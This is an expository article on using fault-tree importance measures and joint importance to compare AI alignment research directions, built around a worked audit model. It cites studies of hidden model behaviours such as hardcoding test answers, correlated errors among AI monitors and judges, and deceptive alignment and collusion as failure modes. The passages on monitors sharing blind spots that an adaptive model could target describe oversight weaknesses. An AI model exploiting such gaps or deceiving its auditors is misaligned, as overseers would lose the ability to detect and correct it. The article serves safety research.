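# Complementarity and joint importance among AI alignment research directions

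## Risk models and one-at-a-time importance scores

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Its research directions are distinct lines of work, such as new training methods, tools for reading a model's internal computations, or better ways of auditing a model before release. Funders and laboratories cannot pursue all of them fully, so they need a way to compare them. One approach, taken from nuclear and aerospace engineering, is to build a quantitative risk model, which computes the probability of a harm from the probabilities of the smaller failures that lead to it. The risk model represents a research direction by how much those probabilities would change if the research succeeded. An importance measure is a score for how much a failure, or a group of failures, matters to the harm.

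Analysts usually compute these scores for one failure at a time. This works well enough when the benefits of different research directions add up, but badly when the directions are complements, meaning that together they reduce risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. It implanted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and gave AI agents various tools for finding them. One of the behaviours was cheating on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases and presenting the result as a complete solution. One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations down into features that people can interpret. On the cheating model, it brought up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which bear directly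 on the hidden behaviour. The agents still failed to detect the cheating. They asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and did not probe for hardcoded tests.

Judged by its effect on that audit, the sparse autoencoder would score near zero. Better audit practice would also score near zero if the auditors had no tool to give them evidence. Both scores would be correct for each direction on its own, but a funder who relied on them would pass over two directions that together might have caught the cheating model.

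### Fault trees and cut sets

Fault tree analysis works backwards from a chosen harm, called the top event. The analyst lists the failures that could cause it, then breaks down each failure in the same way until reaching basic events, which are failures or conditions that the analyst assigns a probability and does not break down further. Logic gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

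In safety work, an AND gate describes layers of protection that must all fail for harm to occur, and an OR gate describes a chain that fails if any link does. If the basic events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the input probabilities. At an OR gate, it is one minus the probability that none of the inputs occurs.

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event of a fault tree, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. One tree can have minimal cut sets of different sizes. Analysts use the list of these sets as a compact inventory of the ways a system can fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts both fault trees and minimal cut sets for discussing AI risk.

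*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of catastrophic failures in nuclear plants. The paper also explains why the method transfers imperfectly to AI. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail, and this assumption does not hold for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings. If the analyst leaves a failure out of the model, a research direction aimed at that failure scores zero, whatever its merits. Researchers also disagree about which kind of model suits which kind of AI risk. The alternatives include event trees, which run forward from an initiating event, and Bayesian networks, which represent dependencies between variables.

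### A running example

A small model makes the scores concrete. Its numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing about real systems.

Suppose a developer audits each new model before deployment. The top event is that a dangerously misaligned model passes the audit and is deployed. It depends on three basic events. Training produces a dangerously misaligned model with probability p = 0.10. The audit tools provide no usable evidence about such a model with probability x = 0.90. The auditors fail to turn evidence into a finding with probability y = 0.90. Because y describes the auditors' skill, it applies whether or not the tools provide usable evidence in a particular audit.

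In the tree, an OR gate joins the two audit failures, because either is enough for the audit to miss the problem. An AND gate then joins a missed problem to the misaligned model. The two minimal cut sets are misalignment with an evidence failure and misalignment with a finding failure. Misalignment alone is not a cut set, since a working audit would stop the model. All three events together form a cut set, but not a minimal one.

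If the events are independent, the audit misses a misaligned model with probability x + y − xy. The subtraction keeps cases in which both audit failures occur from counting twice. With these numbers the result is 0.99. The audit succeeds only when the tools and the auditors both do their part, which happens with probability 0.10 × 0.10, or one time in a hundred. The whole risk is therefore

p(x + y − xy) = 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.0990.

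Suppose three research directions each lower one probability in the model. Direction T improves training and cuts p to 0.08. Direction I produces better interpretability tools and cuts x to 0.10. Direction U improves audit practice, meaning how auditors use whatever evidence they get, and cuts y to 0.10. Limiting each direction to one probability keeps the example small. In a larger model, one direction could change several, as when an interpretability tool also helps developers correct training.

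| Direction | Change if it succeeds | Risk afterwards | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (training) | p from 0.10 to 0.08 | 0.0792 | 0.0198 |
| I (interpretability tools) | x from 0.90 to 0.10 | 0.0910 | 0.0080 |
| U (audit practice) | y from 0.90 to 0.10 | 0.0910 | 0.0080 |

Direction T scores about two and a half times as high as either of the others, although it is a much more modest achievement, removing a fifth of the misaligned models. Direction I cuts the tools' failure rate from 90% to 10%, but the audit's success rate rises only from 1% to 9% because the auditors still waste 90% of the evidence. Direction U cuts that waste to 10%, but on its own it also raises the success rate only to 9%, because the tools still fail 90% of the time. A funder who ranked directions by these individual gains would choose T and put I and U joint last, even though I and U together would reduce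 the risk by 0.0800.

Most current AI risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified because capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. In the audit example, a model that is good at concealment might leave little evidence and mislead the auditors about what remains. Dependence between the two audit failures would barely affect the total, which must lie between 0.090 and 0.100, but it could change the single gains much more. If the tools and the auditors always failed on the same occasions, direction I alone would remove no risk, because the auditors would still fail in every case where the tools had improved.

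### Birnbaum importance

The oldest standard score is Birnbaum importance, which the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. *Importance of Basic Events*, by Haugen and Rausand, defines it as the rate at which the probability of the top event changes as the probability of one basic event changes and all the others stay fixed. This rate equals the risk when the basic event is certain minus the risk when it is impossible.

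The score is x + y − xy = 0.99 for misalignment, p(1 − y) = 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 for an evidence failure, and p(1 − x) = 0.01 for a finding failure. The expression p(1 − y) is the probability that the outcome depends on the tools, because the model is misaligned and the auditors would make good use of evidence if they had any.

In a fault tree with independent events, the risk is a linear function of each event's probability when the others are held fixed. Multiplying an event's Birnbaum importance by the reduction in its probability therefore gives the exact reduction in risk from that change alone, even if the change is large. For T this is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, and for I it is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.0080, as in the table above.

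*Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) shows that ranking by Birnbaum importance assumes every probability will change by the same small amount. Research directions don't meet this assumption, so ranking them this way can mislead. In the example, direction I changes its probability forty times as much as direction T does. The Birnbaum score for misalignment is 99 times the score for evidence failures, but the actual gain from T is only about 2.5 times the gain from I.

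Haugen and Rausand point out a further weakness: the score does not depend on the event's own probability. Tools that fail 90% of the time and tools that fail 1% of the time get the same Birnbaum importance, so long as p and y are unchanged. They suggest that an analyst start with rough estimates, compute the scores, and then look for good data only on the events that score high. This is sound advice for estimating today's risk, but less sound for choosing research. In the example, it would leave x and y as rough guesses, even though the score of each is low only because the other is high.

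### Risk achievement worth

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two scores for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Risk achievement worth is the risk when a basic event is certain, divided by the present risk. It is meant for deciding which features of a plant most need reliability assurance and maintenance. Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk when the event is impossible, and it is meant for choosing improvements.

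Misalignment has a risk achievement worth of 0.99/0.099, or 10, meaning that the risk would be ten times its current level if every model were misaligned. Evidence failure and finding failure each have a risk achievement worth of 0.100/0.099, or 1.01. Losing the tools altogether would raise the risk by about 1%, because the tools already fail nine times in ten and auditors fail to use most of the evidence the tools do supply.

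The score of 1.01 is useful for deciding whether to maintain the present tools. It is almost no help in deciding whether to build better ones, so a funder would be wrong to treat it as a verdict on interpretability research. Risk reduction worth is more relevant to that decision. For evidence failures it is 0.099/0.090, or 1.1, so perfect tools would cut the risk by about a tenth if nothing else changed. For misalignment it has no finite value, because without misaligned models there would be no risk left in this tree.

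### Two definitions of Fussell-Vesely importance

The third common score, Fussell-Vesely importance, expresses an event's contribution as a share of the total risk. The name is used for two calculations, whose results differ by a factor of ten on these numbers.

Haugen and Rausand define Fussell-Vesely importance as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the basic event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. For an evidence failure, the relevant cut set has probability px = 0.09, and dividing by the total risk of 0.099 gives 0.909. Other analysts use the name for the share of risk that would disappear if the basic event became impossible. Setting x to zero leaves a risk of 0.090, so the share is 1 − 0.090/0.099, or 0.091.

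The gap arises because, when a misaligned model gets through the audit, the tools and the auditors have usually both failed. On average, out of eleven such cases, both failed in nine, only the tools failed in one, and only the auditors failed in one. The tools therefore failed in ten of the eleven, but perfect tools would have prevented only one, because the auditors also failed in the other nine.

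Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, describe the same distinction in general terms. Under the cut-set definition, a component counts if it belongs to at least one failed cut set. Under a definition based on repair, it counts only if fixing it would restore the system, which requires it to belong to every failed cut set. They add that Fussell had in mind safety systems, where the chance of two minimal cut sets failing at once is negligible, so the two measures are virtually identical. In the audit example, however, the two cut sets fail together in nine of the eleven harmful cases.

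The definitions give nearly the same result when the probabilities are small. If x and y were both 0.01, the cut-set share would be 0.503 and the removable share 0.497, a difference too small to affect any practical decision. But AI safeguards may fail more often than that. In the AuditBench experiments, the agent with ordinary chat access to the model identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs and missed it in nearly two-thirds. Those behaviours were artificial, and a more capable agent might do better, but the failure rate would have to be far lower before analysts could treat failure as rare.

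In *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) argue that analysts should set priorities by the removable share, which they call fractional contribution to distinguish it from the cut-set definition. Their example is a system that fails when any two of three components A, B and C fail. When all three are down, A belongs to a failed cut set, but repairing A changes nothing because B and C are enough to keep the system down. The cut-set definition counts such cases towards A's importance, while the removable share leaves them out. If each component failed half the time, A would score 0.75 under the cut-set definition and 0.50 under the removable share.

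They also warn that the rare-event approximation hides this problem. It adds up the probabilities of the cut sets and ignores their overlap, which makes the two definitions always coincide. In the audit example, it gives a total risk of 0.18, nearly twice the true figure. It also gives evidence failures a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.5 under both definitions, which is far from both exact answers.

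The choice of definition can mislead in practice. The software maker PTC's manual page *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure* gives the cut-set definition and recommends using the score to select which basic event to improve. Someone who followed that advice here would see a score of 0.909 for evidence failures, fund interpretability tools because of it, and then find that even perfect tools removed only 9% of the risk. The high score is still useful for correctly predicting what investigators would find after a harmful release, which is that the tools had nearly always failed to give usable evidence.

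### Reading the scores together

| Score | Misalignment (p) | Evidence failure (x) | Finding failure (y) | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Effect of a small change in the event's probability |
| Risk achievement worth | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 | Deciding what to maintain |
| Fussell-Vesely, removable share | 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | Most that removing the event could achieve |
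| Fussell-Vesely, cut-set share | 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | How often the event takes part in the harm |

All four rows put misalignment first and tie the two audit failures. This agreement is weaker support for direction T than it might look, because the measures summarize the same calculation and so cannot independently check one another. Borgonovo works out the algebra that links them and shows that an analyst who has two, such as Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, can often derive the rest without running the model again.

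A more direct way to compare options is to calculate how each would change the risk itself. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), recommended this to the US nuclear regulator as the best basis for decisions, and treated importance scores as an aid for when the calculation is difficult. For research directions, this means putting the expected change into the model and computing the new risk, as in the table of gains for T, I and U. This avoids the Birnbaum ranking's assumption of equal changes and the ambiguity of Fussell-Vesely importance. But it still values interpretability tools on the assumption that auditors will keep wasting nine-tenths of the evidence, even though direction U aims to change that.

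## How two research directions interact

If direction U has already cut the auditors' waste of evidence to 10%, direction I lowers the risk from 0.0910 to 0.0190. This reduction of 0.0720 is nine times the 0.0080 reduction that direction I achieves on its own.

Reliability engineers measure this kind of interaction with joint reliability importance. *Joint reliability-importance of two edges in an undirected network* (Hong and Lie, 1993) introduced the measure to describe how two links jointly affect whether a source stays connected to a destination. *Joint Failure Importance for Noncoherent Fault Trees* (Lu and Jiang, 2007) describes the fault-tree version as the change in one basic event's Birnbaum importance when the probability of another changes. In the audit model, the score for an evidence failure, p(1 − y), falls from 0.09 to 0.01 as y rises from 0.10 to 0.90, a rate of −0.10 per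 unit of y.

This rate is a mixed second derivative. Differentiating the risk p(x + y − xy) with respect to x gives p(1 − y), and differentiating that with respect to y gives −p, or −0.10. With independent events, the rate also equals the risk when both failures are certain, plus the risk when both are impossible, minus the two risks when one is certain and the other impossible. Here that is 0.10 + 0 − 0.10 − 0.10 = −0.10.

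### Why the sign depends on how the model is written

Hong and Lie's measure starts from reliability, the probability that a system works, as a function of the probabilities that its parts work. A fault tree gives risk as a function of failure probabilities. Switching between the two forms reverses the sign of a pair's score.

In the audit model, let a = 1 − x be the probability that the tools give usable evidence and b = 1 − y the probability that the auditors use it well. The reliability is then 1 − p + pab, and its mixed derivative with respect to a and b is +p, or +0.10. This has the opposite sign from the mixed derivative of risk because switching each of the two variables from failure to success reverses the sign once, and switching from risk to reliability reverses it a third time. Birnbaum importance is the same in both forms because it involves switching only one variable and the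 outcome, so the two reversals cancel.

Both sign conventions are in use. *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017) measures reliability and follows Hagstrom's earlier definition, under which a positive score marks complements and a negative score marks substitutes. *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants* (Borgonovo) includes an example that uses failure probabilities, where a positive score means that the failures reinforce each other. A reader who applied Hagstrom's definition to that example would mistake backups for complements.

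From here on, joint importance means the mixed derivative of risk with respect to two failure probabilities. If two research directions each lower a different one of these probabilities, they are complements when joint importance is negative and substitutes when it is positive.

### Steps in a chain, and backups

Two simple arrangements produce the two signs of joint importance. In the first, a safeguard has two steps that must both work, so a fault tree joins their failures with an OR gate. If the steps fail with probabilities x and y, the safeguard works with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). If the danger it guards against arises with probability p, the risk is p[1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)], and the joint importance is −p. Improvements to the two steps are complements because each step is useful only when the other works.

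In the second arrangement, either of two safeguards can stop the harm alone, so an AND gate joins their failures. If they miss the harm with probabilities u and v, the risk is puv and the joint importance is +p. Improvements to the safeguards are substitutes because when one catches a case, the other no longer needs to.

The next table shows the same two improvements applied to both arrangements. Each improvement cuts a failure probability from 0.90 to 0.10, and p is 0.10 throughout. The left column shows the audit model with directions I and U.

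| | Two steps of one safeguard | Two safeguards that back each other up |
|---|---|---|
| Present risk | 0.0990 | 0.0810 |
| Reduction from either improvement alone | 0.0080 | 0.0720 |
| Further reduction from adding the other | 0.0720 | 0.0080 |
| Reduction from both | 0.0800 | 0.0800 |

Making both improvements saves the same amount in each column, but a funder who considered only the gain from each improvement by itself would see a ninefold difference between research on steps and research on backups.

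In the audit model the joint saving of 0.0800 is five times the sum of the single gains, 0.0160. The scores reproduce it exactly. The change in risk is each event's Birnbaum importance times the change in its probability, plus the joint importance times the product of the two changes:

0.01 × (−0.80) + 0.01 × (−0.80) + (−0.10) × (−0.80) × (−0.80)
= −0.0080 − 0.0080 − 0.0640
= −0.0800.

The product of the two changes is 0.64, so the interaction term is −0.10 × 0.64 = −0.0640, which accounts for four-fifths of the saving. Borgonovo proved that this kind of expansion is exact for any fault tree and for changes of any size, as long as it includes any interactions among three or more events.

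Interaction matters much less when the changes are small. If I and U each lowered their probability by only 0.01, the interaction term would account for about a twentieth of the combined benefit. Single scores therefore work reasonably well for minor improvements to an existing safeguard but poorly for research that might transform one.

A direction can be a complement to one line of work and a substitute for another. Better training (T) and better interpretability tools (I) are substitutes in the audit model, because an audit doesn't need to stop a model that training has already made safe. Their joint importance is 1 − y = 0.10. Multiplying this by the changes of 0.02 and 0.80 gives an overlap of 0.0016, so the combined gain from T and I is 0.0262, less than the 0.0278 sum of their separate gains.

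In *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems*, Dewan and Jain worked out the sign of joint importance for longer chains in which some stages contain backups. If the components are independent, two of them are substitutes only if they belong to the same group of backups. Two interpretability methods that can each supply the evidence for an audit would therefore be substitutes, and each would complement better audit practice.

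Maintenance engineers have measured how ignoring these signs can delay a system's recovery. In *Determination of Corrective Maintenance Priorities Using Joint Reliability Importance*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2007) simulated a system of eight components, five of which had failed. Repairing them in order of individual (Birnbaum) importance left the system down after two repairs. When the second repair was instead the highest-ranked component that complemented the first, the system was running after two repairs, with a reliability of 0.86. Across 100 random sets of failure probabilities, this change made no difference in 26 and did not slow recovery in the others. The original order failed because the first two components repaired backed each other up, while another stage of the chain stayed broken. Ranking research directions by their individual gains can fail in the same way, though research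 is less certain to succeed than a repair.

### Interactions among three or more events

When three probabilities change, the expansion gains a term in the product of all three changes. Its coefficient is the third mixed derivative, which is −1 in the audit model. If T, I and U all succeed, the change in risk is the sum of the following terms.

| Terms | Contribution to the change in risk |
|---|---|
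| T, I and U singly | −0.0358 |
| T with I, and T with U | +0.0032 |
| I with U | −0.0640 |
| T, I and U together | +0.0128 |
| Total | −0.0838 |

The last interaction arises because better training removes a fifth of the misaligned models, so a good audit has a fifth fewer to stop. This reduces the benefit of combining I with U by a fifth of 0.0640, or 0.0128. A three-way score therefore measures how the interaction within a pair changes as a third event becomes more or less likely, and its sign does not show whether the three directions are complements or substitutes.

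A pairwise score near zero can hide a large interaction when a third step usually fails. Suppose a finding prevents harm only if managers act on it, and they fail to act with probability 0.90. The joint importance of evidence and finding failures drops from −0.10 to −0.01, because managers don't act on most good findings. Cutting all three failure probabilities to 0.10 would still reduce harm by 0.0728. The single terms account for 0.0024 of that, the three pairs for 0.0192, and the three-way interaction for the remaining 0.0512, or about 70% of the total, so an analyst who stopped at pairs would miss most of the benefit.

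A joint importance score can also be zero because opposite effects cancel. Suppose a developer halts a release when at least two of three monitors raise an alarm, and each monitor has an independent 50% chance of detecting a misaligned model. If the third monitor is silent, the other two are complements because both must raise an alarm, but if the third has raised one, they are substitutes because either is enough. The two cases are equally likely, so the joint importance of the two monitors is zero. Raising one monitor's detection rate to 90% increases the chance of halting the release from 50% to 70%, and doing the same for a second increases it to 90%, but improving the third adds only 7.2 percentage points. *Joint reliability importance of k-out-of-n systems* (2002) identifies where the sign of joint importance changes in systems that need a certain number of their components to work.

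Whether an analyst can safely consider only pairwise interactions depends on the size of the changes. In Borgonovo's example, a system fails only when all three of its components fail, which have failure probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30. The pairwise scores range from 0.01 to 0.30, and the three-way score is 1. If every probability rises by the same amount, the three-way term is negligible up to a change of about 0.05 and matters once the change exceeds 0.10. Directions I and U each change a probability by 0.80, which is well above 0.10.

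The rare-event approximation ignores the overlap between minimal cut sets, which can remove the interaction. Borgonovo shows that it gives two events zero joint importance unless some minimal cut set contains both. No minimal cut set in the audit model contains both audit failures, so the approximation gives them zero joint importance. The approximate risk is px + py, which makes I and U look independent and gives each a single gain of 0.08, ten times the true value.

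This problem arises in any ordinary fault tree. The approximate risk is a sum of products of failure probabilities, all with positive signs, so no pair of events can come out as complements. Nuclear risk assessment software such as SAPHIRE offers this approximation as an option, which anyone looking for complementary research would have to turn off.

### When failures are dependent

The calculations so far assume independent failures. Eryilmaz and colleagues suggest that reliability researchers may often assume this for mathematical convenience. In real systems, components can face the same stress, share a load, or fail because another component has failed. Dependence can also come from the structure of the model. Hong, Koo and Lie (2000) point out in *Computation of joint reliability importance of two gate events* that two branches of a fault tree are statistically dependent if the same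 basic event appears in both. For example, if two monitors read the same activity log, a gap in the log would cause both to miss the same activity.

Armstrong (1995), in *Joint reliability-importance of components*, extended joint importance to dependent components. The values become harder to calculate because the formula can include covariances. For two failures, the covariance is the probability that both occur minus the product of their separate probabilities. Armstrong found that the signs of the values keep their meaning, so an analyst can still use them to tell complements from substitutes.

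How much a second safeguard contributes can depend heavily on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 30% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the actions, so adding the second monitor reduces the share missed by 21 percentage points. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.105, and both miss 0.09 + 0.105 = 19.5% of the actions. The second monitor's contribution halves to 10.5 percentage points, although its own miss rate is still 30%.

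If two monitors each miss a fraction m of cases, and their misses have correlation r, the second catches an additional fraction m(1 − m)(1 − r) of all cases. When r = 1, it catches no additional cases because it misses exactly the same ones as the first.

Similar failures weaken backups, but they slightly help a single safeguard whose steps form a chain. When only two events depend on each other, the error from assuming independence equals their covariance times their joint importance. In the audit model, a correlation of 0.5 between evidence and finding failures gives a covariance of 0.045. Multiplying this by the joint importance of −0.10 gives a change of −0.0045, which lowers the risk from 0.0990 to 0.0945. The audit succeeds more often because the tools and the auditors tend to do well on the same occasions.

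### Correlated failures in AI oversight

A correlation of 0.5 is close to what researchers have measured between language models that check other AI systems. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that review an AI agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. The test set included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed rules that matched patterns in the text missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, almost exactly what independence predicts.

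Part of the correlation between the judges probably arises because some actions are harder to assess than others. Yang estimated that part at 32% to 62%, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted a miss. The evidence that the rules were nearly independent was also weaker on a separate set of cases, where they missed over half of the harmful actions. On those cases, the combination performed about midway between what would be expected under independence and under complete overlap.

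Adding judges may not add much evidence if their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten language-model judges which of two responses was better. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

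*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and also among models that share a developer or an architecture. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. If Hossain and colleagues' result holds more widely, buying a backup monitor from another supplier will do little to make its errors independent of the first monitor's.

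Using a different kind of system may not be enough to make errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with two decision models, another type of judge, and found that errors were correlated across the two types. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) replicated Knight and Leveson's classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Five coding agents, running on 23 models, produced 48 programs from the original specification, and many had failures in common.

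### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

These experiments measure existing safeguards on tasks with known answers. No such data exist for techniques meant to align much more capable systems, so researchers have to reason from how each technique works. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does this for seven techniques and seven failure modes. It defines a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

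Layering several techniques gives more protection when their failures are independent. Ten independent techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail with probability one in ten billion. If the ten always failed together, that probability would be 0.1, which is worse than relying on a single technique that fails with probability 0.01.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by rewarding responses that people prefer, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's judgments, guided by written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two models argue opposing sides before a human judge. Iterated distillation and amplification has a person break a hard task into parts for weaker models to solve, then trains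 a stronger model on the results. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed type of system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

The first failure mode is that developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance a technique brings, often called a safety tax. The second is that models become very capable, or that their capability jumps suddenly. The third is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends early in its development to share its developers' goals. The fourth is collusion between models, and the fifth is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code produces bad behaviour much more widely. The last two are that checking work is not much easier than doing it, and that models generalize from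 alignment training in dangerous ways.

For each technique and failure mode, Dung and Mai asked whether the failure mode would undermine how the technique is supposed to work. RLHF, for example, is vulnerable to very high capability because people can no longer judge the model's answers. It is not vulnerable to collusion between models, because the feedback comes from people. In the table of their ratings below, "yes" means the technique is prone to the failure mode and "?" means the answer is unclear.

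| Technique | Safety tax | High or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking is hard | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
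| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The cheap techniques that fit current training methods have nearly the same weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical ratings, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three together is risky. They also argue that if safety techniques share most of their failure modes, catastrophe is more likely than it may appear and developers should be more cautious.

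Debate and representation engineering overlap much less, sharing only one weakness, dangerous generalization. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering could miss, and representation engineering avoids most of the conditions that threaten debate. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on fitting debate into present training methods, so that developers could use the two together. It is unclear whether this is possible, because debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and alignment in the same process, while current methods mostly add alignment afterwards.

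They also see promise in Scientist AI and iterated distillation and amplification, which have few failure modes apart from their cost. They suggest public funding for both, because companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to accept the safety tax. They consider Scientist AI the more tractable. They single out generalization from alignment training as a research priority, because it threatens every technique on the list except Scientist AI.

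Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some ratings in their table do not match their discussion. The table does not count deception or collusion as a failure mode for iterated distillation and amplification, but the discussion says that the models working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. The table also leaves it unclear whether high capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, while the discussion counts it as one. Their sample of techniques leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, so the results do not show how far an audit would share the weaknesses of the training that came before it.

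A larger limitation is that two techniques can share a failure mode even when their failures are barely correlated. Suppose two techniques each fail 30% of the time, and one condition makes both fail. If that condition holds 10% of the time and their other failures are independent, the correlation is about 0.26. If it holds 1% of the time, the correlation is about 0.02. Both situations would look the same in the table. To choose between research directions, a funder would also need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails when it holds.

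### The value of failing differently

Even without those numbers, the comparison supports Dung and Mai's advice that funders should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from existing techniques to one that fails less often but in the same circumstances. With a correlation of 0.5, the two monitors both miss 19.5% of cases. If the developer replaced the second with an independent monitor that missed half of all cases, the pair would miss only 15%. The new pair would do worse than the original only if the replacement missed more than 65% of cases.

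Research can also reduce the correlation between existing safeguards, perhaps by training two monitors on different data or by removing a cause of failure that affects both. Suppose each monitor misses 30% of cases and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, so that both miss 19.5% of cases. Reducing the correlation to zero would lower that share to 9%, while halving one monitor's miss rate and leaving the correlation at 0.5 would lower it only to 12.7%. Yet the work on correlation would score zero in a risk model that represents research by changes in each monitor's own miss rate, because both rates stay at 30%. The model can capture the benefit only if it includes the shared cause as a separate basic event under both monitors.

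Yang's experiments include cases of this mismatch. Adding rules about cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught no harmful action that the old rules and a group of three judges had all missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, but still caught a few that groups of three judges had missed. Summed over the four possible groups of three judges, the full rule layer caught 86 such misses, while the fourth judge caught 22. These counts treat referring an action to a human as a miss. When Yang counted referrals as catches, the rule layer caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21.

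However, greater independence does not always make up for a loss of accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six capable judges with five weaker ones that made different errors, which doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a simple majority vote of this group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best judges alone. The weaker judges added new information, but they were wrong too often for their votes to count equally.

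These correlations also come from tests in which nobody was adapting to the safeguards. Two monitors that fail independently on ordinary cases could still fail together against a model that had learned what each one misses. Yang warns developers not to treat near-independence on such tests as protection against an adaptive attacker who targets the cases both layers miss.

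## The importance of a group of events

Pairwise scores become unwieldy in a large risk model. A model with 20 basic events has 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups, and an important interaction may appear only when three or more events change together. Analysts can instead change a chosen set of events together and measure how much the risk changes, which is the set's group importance.

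Research directions usually need a group score. Better interpretability tools might affect at least three basic events by giving auditors more evidence, helping developers notice a fault during training and making a monitor more accurate after release. Several directions can also contribute to a single safeguard, as I and U both do to the audit. Nuclear analysts had the same problem with plant equipment, because one pump can fail to start, fail to keep running or be out for repair. Borgonovo quotes the usual advice to treat all the events that a proposed change would affect as one group.

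### Setting every member to zero or one

Two of the single-event scores also apply directly to groups. The removable share (the risk-removed form of Fussell-Vesely importance) is the fraction of the present risk that disappears if every event in the group becomes impossible. Group risk achievement worth is the risk if every event in the group is certain, divided by the present risk. The results below are for the audit model, where the present risk is 0.0990.

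| Group | Risk if all members are impossible | Removable share | Risk if all members are certain | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (p) | 0 | 1 | 0.990 | 10 |
| Evidence failure (x) | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 1.01 |
| Finding failure (y) | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 1.01 |
| x and y | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.01 |
| p and x | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 10.1 |

The removable shares of x and y add up to 0.182, but the pair scores 1. An audit with both perfect tools and perfect auditors stops every misaligned model. If only the tools are perfect, the auditors' failures remain, and perfect auditors without perfect tools still lack evidence.

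Under the cut-set definition, adding the individual scores instead overstates the pair's importance. Each audit failure scores 0.909, so the sum is 1.818, but the pair's true score is 1 because every minimal cut set contains one of them. Borgonovo's rule that cut-set scores add up for events under the same OR gate holds only when failures are rare enough that two cut sets almost never occur together.

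Risk achievement worth is no higher for the pair than for either failure alone, because either one already defeats the audit. For backups, it is higher for the pair, but the removable share is not. Suppose either of two safeguards could stop a dangerous model, and each independently misses 1% of them. Losing one multiplies the risk by 100 and losing both multiplies it by 10,000, while the removable share is 1 for each safeguard and for the pair. A funder looking for complements should therefore compute group removable shares. Group risk achievement worth is the better score for a developer who wants to know which safeguards must not lapse at the same time.

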